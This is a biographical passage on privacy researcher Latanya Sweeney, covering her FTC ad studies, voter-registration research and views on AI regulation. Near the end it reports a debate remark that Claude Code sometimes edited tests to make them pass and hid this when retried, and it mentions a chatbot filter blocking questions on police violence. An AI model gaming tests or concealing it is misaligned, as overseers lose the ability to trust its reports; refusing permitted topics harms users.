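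According to the FTC's *2014 Privacy and Data Security Update*, the agency's main authority came from a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and it also enforced laws on credit reporting and equal access to credit. The commissioners, not the chief technologist, decided whether to bring a case or make a rule. *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Lorrie Cranor Chief Technologist* (2015), the announcement of one of Sweeney's successors, described the role as primarily advising the chairwoman and the commission on technology and policy.

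Sweeney used her position at the FTC to run experiments and start discussions. She wrote for the agency's technology blog, which she wanted to use to draw in outside experts, according to the Harvard Privacy Tools Project. In a May 2014 post, she wrote that she alone was responsible for the content and that it did not necessarily reflect the commission's views. She also brought in four summer research fellows, including Jinyan Zang, who later worked with her at Harvard.

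She and Zang presented their main experiment at an FTC workshop on big data on September 15, 2014. Sweeney and Zang (2014) began with the *Pittsburgh Courier*, once the most widely circulated Black newspaper in the country. Its staff used to review and approve every ad, but by 2014 an automated system chose the ads for its website in the time a page took to load. Sweeney and Zang asked which ads such systems show to readers of sites that serve a particular community.

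They went about it as follows:

1. They used top-ranked online articles about the best and worst credit cards to list 25 highly praised cards and 25 harshly criticized ones.
2. They picked out the most praised card, American Express Blue, and the most criticized, First Premier.
3. They looked up where an ad for each card had appeared in the archive of MixRank, a company that records online ads. Its records leave out targeting based on a visitor's past browsing, so any pattern had to come from the sites themselves.
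4. They compared samples of the sites that had carried each ad.

The American Express ad appeared mostly on sites about education, including those of *Harvard Magazine* and the *Yale Alumni Magazine*. The First Premier ad appeared on omegapsiphi2011.com, a site for the centenary of Omega Psi Phi, a historically Black fraternity founded at Howard University. The fraternity's members are college-educated, so a system that simply matched the better card to educated readers should have treated their site like those of the alumni magazines.

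The example is striking, but it is thin evidence of racial targeting. The same sample of First Premier sites includes a G.I. Joe fan club, a site about the singer James Taylor and one about the American Civil War. One Black fraternity among two dozen miscellaneous sites could easily be a coincidence. Sweeney and Zang seem to have recognized this, because they then proposed broader tests of whether a site's popularity, content or audience racial makeup predicted which card it would advertise.

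Sweeney presented another comparison at an FTC workshop on October 29, where the program listed her as a former chief technologist. She and a summer fellow had collected 60 ads from the *Miami Herald*'s website and 51 from its Spanish-language sister paper, *El Nuevo Herald*. The English site carried more general shopping ads, while the Spanish site carried more ads for phone service and fast food. The samples were small, and advertisers may have legitimate reasons for treating the two audiences differently. Ashkan Soltani succeeded her in November, and she returned to Harvard, according to the Benton Institute's *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Ashkan Soltani as Chief Technologist*.

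Sweeney admired the FTC's staff but came to think they lacked the means to do their job on the internet. In March 2026, at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, she called the agency "kind of the police department of the Internet" and said its people worked for the underdog without recognition. But she said that everything they knew how to do was in "brick and mortar buildings", that this had not changed since 2014, and that the agency's ability to test and regulate was "totally non-existent online".

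Around the time Sweeney served at the FTC, the agency settled charges that PaymentsMD, a health billing company, had used the sign-up process for an online billing portal to obtain consent to collect patients' detailed medical information. In 2016 the FTC reached its first settlement with a mobile advertising network, InMobi, over tracking people's locations without permission, and FTC technologists published an explanation of how the tracking worked, according to the agency's *Blog Posts Tagged with Big data*.

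Her criticism is more convincing in cases of discrimination. An investigator can establish that a sign-up page is misleading by reading it, or that an app tracks people by examining a phone. Finding out whether an ad system treats Black and white people differently takes thousands of searches, and the company can change the system before anyone has finished. At the debate Sweeney cited Facebook, which had promised to fix housing ads that disadvantaged some racial groups. Her students tested the fix a few months later and, by her account, found it worse than the original.

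### Technology Science

In 2015 Sweeney became editor-in-chief of *Technology Science*, a new online journal about the unforeseen consequences of technology. The Data Privacy Lab publishes it, and 47 researchers and legal experts from 30 universities founded it, according to WIA Report's *Harvard Scholar Leads New Technology Journal*. It publishes the kind of experiment that other journals had rejected when she tried to publish the Weld case. It has also published several of Sweeney's own studies, including the full account of her Washington hospital experiment, even though she edits the journal and her own lab publishes it.

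Sweeney also taught students to run such experiments, in courses she calls her "save the world" classes. She told the Harvard Kennedy School magazine that the method is "not rocket science". In 2018 Harvard turned this teaching into a Program in Technology Science, which prepares students to work as technologists in government, civil society and technology companies.

Two of the journal's studies tested whether government websites could verify their users' identities. In *Voter Identity Theft*, published in 2017, Sweeney, Ji Su Yoo and Zang examined the websites where Americans could change their voter registration. An impostor who changed a voter's address could cause trouble at the polling place or send a postal ballot to the wrong home. The team checked what proof of identity each site required, then looked for sources of that information and their prices.

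Sweeney and her team found that in 2016 an impostor could submit changes to voter registrations through the websites of 35 states and the District of Columbia. The sites asked for details such as a name, birth date and address, often with a driver's license number or part of a Social Security number. An impostor could get these details from government offices, data brokers and illegal online markets. The team estimated that an automated attack on 1 percent of registrations across all these sites would cost roughly $10,000 to $25,000.

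The researchers did not submit any false changes, so their study showed that an impostor could get past the identity questions, but not that election officials would miss thousands of unusual requests. It also did not find that anyone had carried out such an attack. Still, a voter would have been unlikely to discover a false change before election day, so Sweeney's students later built a warning service.

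Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, did carry out his attack. US agencies must invite public comments on many proposals. In October 2019, the federal Medicaid website was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to change its health program for people on low incomes. Weiss adapted GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year, to write comments on the plan, and programmed a bot to submit them. Over four days, the bot submitted 1,001 comments, each worded differently, which made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the site received.

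Weiss then asked 108 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to tell the machine-written comments from the human ones. Although they had practiced on easier examples, they classified the bot's comments correctly only 49.6 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. He withdrew the fake comments so they would not affect the decision on Idaho's plan.

Earlier campaigns had flooded agencies with comments by swapping words in a template, which left patterns that investigators could find. Weiss showed that a single student could produce comments without such patterns. He recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but they are less useful now because AI models can solve many of them. Comments written by today's language models, which are far more capable than GPT-2, would be even harder to detect.

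## The Kennedy School, the Public Interest Tech Lab and her views on AI

In July 2020 Sweeney joined the faculty of Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy, as Professor of the Practice of Government and Technology. She kept a joint professorship in the Department of Government. Until then her "save the world" classes had mainly trained undergraduates, who found more problems each year than they could work on. She wanted graduate students and other universities to take part.

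### The Public Interest Tech Lab

Sweeney launched the Public Interest Tech Lab in June 2021 with a $3 million grant from the Ford Foundation. The lab was part of the Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center, which studies media, politics and public policy. The center announced that the lab would build technology for the public good, support research, and help universities share what they learned. Sweeney said scholars and practitioners too often saw technology as an "abstract black box" and that the lab would let them work with it directly.

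Public interest technology means building, testing or governing technology to benefit society. The name follows the older term "public interest law". When the Public Interest Tech Lab opened, scholars at more than 40 American universities belonged to a network for such work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Humanizing technology*. The Data Privacy Lab became part of the new lab.

### VoteFlare

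VoteFlare grew out of the discovery by Sweeney, Yoo and Zang that an impostor could change a voter's registration online. After a voter signs up, the service monitors their entry in the state's registration records. If the entry changes or disappears, VoteFlare alerts the voter by text, email or phone call so that they can correct the record before election day. Sweeney compares it to credit monitoring. It also resembles Identity Angel, her earlier program for warning people whose Social Security numbers were online.

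The service works regardless of why a record changed, so it can catch a clerical mistake or an official purge as well as fraud. But it protects only people who sign up, and they probably pay more attention to their registration than most voters do.

The lab first tried VoteFlare in Georgia, for the runoff after the November 2020 election, and used it again in the 2022 Texas primary. The Harvard Kennedy School magazine called the Georgia pilot successful but did not report how many people signed up or how many alerts led to a correction. In 2025, the lab published much more detailed results on voter registration from its own studies of state records.

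### Removals from the Ohio voter rolls

On April 22, 2025, *Technology Science* published three studies of voter registration before the 2024 election, each written by Sweeney alone or with Josh Visnaw, VoteFlare's project manager.

*Measuring Mistakes* (Sweeney and Visnaw, 2025) estimated how often Ohio removed eligible people from its voter rolls. In June 2024, officials had announced plans to remove 158,857 registrations for reasons such as death, a change of address or long inactivity. The study compared weekly copies of the state's voter file over five months and counted a removal as an error if the voter later reappeared under the same name and address. By that measure, 1 to 1.5 percent of the removals were errors, or roughly 1,600 to 2,400 people.

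The measure misses people who were still eligible but never noticed their removal, or noticed too late to register again, so the true number of eligible people removed is probably higher. However, officials could make an "error" in this sense without breaking the rules, because long inactivity was one of Ohio's grounds for removal, even for someone who had never moved.

Another study, *A Systematic Review of the 109,119 Voter Registration Drops in Ohio* (Sweeney, 2025), found that the state had removed 109,119 registrations in the final 66 days before the election, a quarter of them in the last 30. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 bars states from systematically removing voters in the last 90 days before a federal election, with exceptions such as death and incarceration. Sweeney used copies of the voter file and automated searches of obituaries and prison records to look for a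 legitimate reason for each removal.

She found an explanation for 87 percent of the removals, which left 14,539 unexplained. The office of Frank LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state, dismissed the research, but a spokesman did not explain those removals either, according to *Before 2024 election* (2025), a news report reprinted by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. News outlets had reported that private citizens were challenging large numbers of registrations in several counties. Sweeney called the idea that those challenges had caused the removals "plausible but unconfirmed".

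That caution is right because some people, for example, die without a published obituary, so a search of obituaries will leave some legitimate removals unexplained. The figure of 14,539 gives Ohio good reason to publish its grounds for each removal, but it is not a count of illegal removals.

In the remaining study, *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw (2025) tested a remedy by sending one text message to inactive voters in Rhode Island and to voters on Ohio's removal list, asking them to update or confirm their registration. In Rhode Island, 10 percent of the people they texted updated their registration, compared with 9 percent of the others. In Ohio the figures were 5 and 4 percent, a difference that Sweeney and Visnaw found statistically significant.

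An extra update for every hundred messages is a small effect, but a text costs very little. The Ohio result may be partly due to how the team found phone numbers. Rhode Island voters had supplied their own, but in Ohio the team bought numbers from data brokers, matching them to voters by name, address and year of birth. People whom a broker can match to a current address are more likely to be alive and still living there. Unless everyone in the comparison group also had matched numbers, this could explain some of the difference.

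The method is also an odd choice for Sweeney, who had spent much of her career warning about what outsiders can do by linking voter lists to commercial data. Here she used the same technique to help the voters.

Sweeney said in a press release from the Public Interest Tech Lab that voting rights organizations already defend the right to vote, "but we also need a non-partisan data watchdog".

### Facebook's documents and personal data

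In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal company documents that she had photographed on her computer screen with a phone. Sweeney's team received about 20,000 of these images and turned them into FBArchive, a searchable website for researchers, journalists and, to a lesser extent, the public.

The photographs were hard to use because Haugen had taken them from different distances and angles and in different light. Facebook's employees wrote in company jargon, so the team compiled a glossary. The team also used a machine learning program to group the documents by topic. Sweeney was especially interested in what the documents revealed about which settings Facebook could change to affect what people saw, and whether it changed them.

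The team also had to remove names, because the images contained messages by ordinary employees and conversations among Facebook users. Sweeney had worked on this problem as a graduate student, when she wrote Scrub to remove names from doctors' notes. Removing names does not make participants anonymous, since a colleague may recognize someone from the project they describe. This is presumably one reason the public gets less access than researchers.

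MyDataCan lets users of participating apps see, delete, share or encrypt their own data. Normally the company behind an app stores this data and decides what to do with it. MyDataCan's weakness is that the app's maker has to agree to take part, and a company that earns money from its users' data has little reason to.

The lab also built MyPrivacyPolls, where whistleblowers can share information anonymously. They can use it to warn about unsafe or unjust data practices, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *time100 ai 2025* (2025). The platform could supply evidence that outsiders rarely get. For example, an employee might have been able to explain the arrest ads in Sweeney's advertising study.

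### Designers as policymakers

Sweeney's views on AI follow from her earlier work on privacy and advertising. She sees AI as the latest stage of a third industrial revolution, which began with the semiconductor in the 1950s. She argues that society had decades to respond to the harms caused by cars and electricity, but that technology now changes in months while policy still takes years.

At the American Museum of Natural History's Asimov debate in March 2026, Sweeney said that "the technology designers are the new policy makers" because their arbitrary decisions determine which rules people live under. She calls the result a technocracy. Her main complaint is that nobody enforces existing US discrimination and consumer protection laws online. She asked whether AI could "at least not break the law".

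The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who chaired the debate, suggested that technology executives might be the lesser evil, since members of Congress often made rules for technology they did not understand. Sweeney answered that companies were best placed to test their own products, but this did not explain why they should have so much power. Later in the evening, Kate Crawford, an AI scholar at the University of Southern California, answered more directly that people vote for their representatives and not for technology executives.

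Sweeney's AI example was an early version of ChatGPT, which she and her students questioned for a semester. They found its answers racist, sexist and misogynist. OpenAI then added a filter, and by her account the chatbot stopped answering questions about police violence against Black people, "as if George Floyd never happened". The example supports her point about designers, because someone at OpenAI had to decide which subjects to block, and that decision affected what millions of people could ask about.

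She had discussed what governments should do about this a year earlier, on *Possible*, a podcast hosted by Aria Finger and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. According to the summary of the episode, *Latanya Sweeney on AI, trust, and privacy* (2025), she wanted regulators to set goals and metrics instead of detailed rules. For content moderation, for instance, a regulator would set the result a platform must achieve and how to measure it, and the platform would choose the method.

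This fits her worry about speed, because a goal can stay the same while products change. But much would then depend on the metric, and companies would lobby for whichever one suited them. In her own advertising study, the result of the 80 percent rule depended on which ads she compared.

### Warranties for AI agents

Sweeney is open to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. When Tyson asked the panel to imagine 2030, Sweeney described agents that knew her preferences, negotiated purchases, represented her in meetings and made her far more productive. Her condition was that each agent come with a warranty and a compliance statement, as a household appliance does. These would set out what the agent will do and how it will represent itself. Similarly, a company selling AI for hiring would have to show that it complies with employment discrimination law.

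Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, objected that companies cannot test everything before release. He said that large models develop unplanned abilities and that testers do not know how to check for abilities they have not yet seen, so companies release a model, find its faults and fix them quickly. He argued that the only way to avoid this would be to ban larger models, which would stop progress. He agreed that companies should be held accountable for breaking the law, but denied that they operate without rules, pointing to US and European law and to pressure from shareholders and consumers.

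Sweeney replied that "people build technologies all the time with warranties and compliance statements". She also complained that outsiders had to find the faults. Her unpaid undergraduates ran experiments to show Google and other companies what was wrong with their products, although the companies had better access and could have run the experiments themselves. When she brought up Facebook's failed attempt to fix its housing ads, Schmidt objected that he was talking about large language models, not social media. She said she had examples for language models too, and that AI was following the pattern of earlier technologies.

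They were partly talking about different tests. Schmidt is right that nobody can write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. But a company that sells a hiring tool knows in advance that the tool must not favor white applicants, and it can check by submitting identical résumés under different names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with human employers. Schmidt said that a model now lasts only three or four months before a better one replaces it, which is a reason to automate such a test and repeat it for every version rather than skip it.

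Her appliance comparison works less well for the agents she hopes to use herself. A toaster's maker can say fairly completely what it will do because it does one thing, but an agent that negotiates and attends meetings will face situations its maker never tested. The maker could still make narrower promises, such as that the agent will always disclose that it is an AI or will never spend more than a set amount.

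Tyson likened her idea to certification by Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of appliances. An outside tester of this kind would offer more protection than a warranty alone, which is only the maker's word. Sweeney's experience with Facebook is a good argument for outside testing.

### Present harms and superintelligence

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, worried instead about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at every mental task. He argued that modern AI can acquire drives nobody intended because developers grow it through training instead of writing it line by line. A system much smarter than people, in his view, could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those drives.

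Sweeney granted that there are "questions about existential harms in the future", but she stressed that many harms are happening now. When Tyson asked her about AI with goals of its own, she said that before discussing what an AI might want, people should ask how a company makes money from it and what the company claims it is for. She blames harm mostly on choices that companies could make differently, whereas Soares thinks the most dangerous behavior is behavior no company would choose.

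Soares agreed that the present harms are real. He also agreed with Schmidt that companies cannot test for everything, but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that fixing AI systems after release is "fine when they are still a lot dumber than the humans", but not once a single failure could be fatal. He called for a treaty that would ban building superintelligence but not restrict self-driving cars or drug discovery. Sweeney proposed conditions for selling AI and did not call for a limit on its capabilities.

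One of Soares's examples also poses a problem for Sweeney's proposal. He described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write a program that passes certain tests, and finding that it sometimes edited the tests to make them easier. When told to try again, it might do the same thing and hide it better. (The museum's transcript attributes these remarks to Schmidt, but the context makes clear that Soares was speaking.) Schmidt answered that the user should tell the system to carry out every step. If an AI system can behave well only for the test, a compliance statement based on that test is much less useful. A warranty would therefore need checks on how the product behaves in use, which is the kind of testing Sweeney taught her students to do.

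### The *Time* list

In 2025 *Time* magazine named Sweeney one of the 100 most influential people in AI. *Time* highlighted MyPrivacyPolls and her studies of technology in voter registration and elections, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025). The Gazette also mentioned "AI Data Communities", a framework she co-wrote to let small and medium-sized companies pool data for building AI tools without giving up privacy.

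The list also included the heads of large AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Sweeney's influence is different, since she is known for testing other people's systems. The Gazette exaggerated when it added that her early research "identified algorithmic bias for the first time", because Friedman and Nissenbaum had analyzed such bias in 1996.

### Leaving Harvard

Sweeney and her spouse, the attorney Sylvia Barrett, became faculty deans of Currier House in 2016 and lived there among about 300 undergraduates. They were the first LGBTQ couple of color to lead one of Harvard's 12 houses for older undergraduates, according to Church and Srivastava's Harvard Crimson article *Currier House Faculty Deans To Step Down at End of Academic Year*. Faculty deans can serve at most two five-year terms, and their second ended in the summer of 2026. Nancy Hill, a professor of education, and Rendall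 Howell were due to take over on July 1, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Deming appoints new faculty deans for Currier House*.

Sweeney also left her professorship in 2026. At the Asimov debate in March she said she taught at the Kennedy School and in Harvard College, and in June her website still listed her Harvard posts. The Shorenstein Center's profile, *Latanya Sweeney*, now calls her a former professor who held her chair "until 2026". It gives no reason for her departure and mentions no new post. It also describes her leadership of the Public Interest Tech Lab and her editorship of *Technology Science* in the past tense, and names no successor for either.
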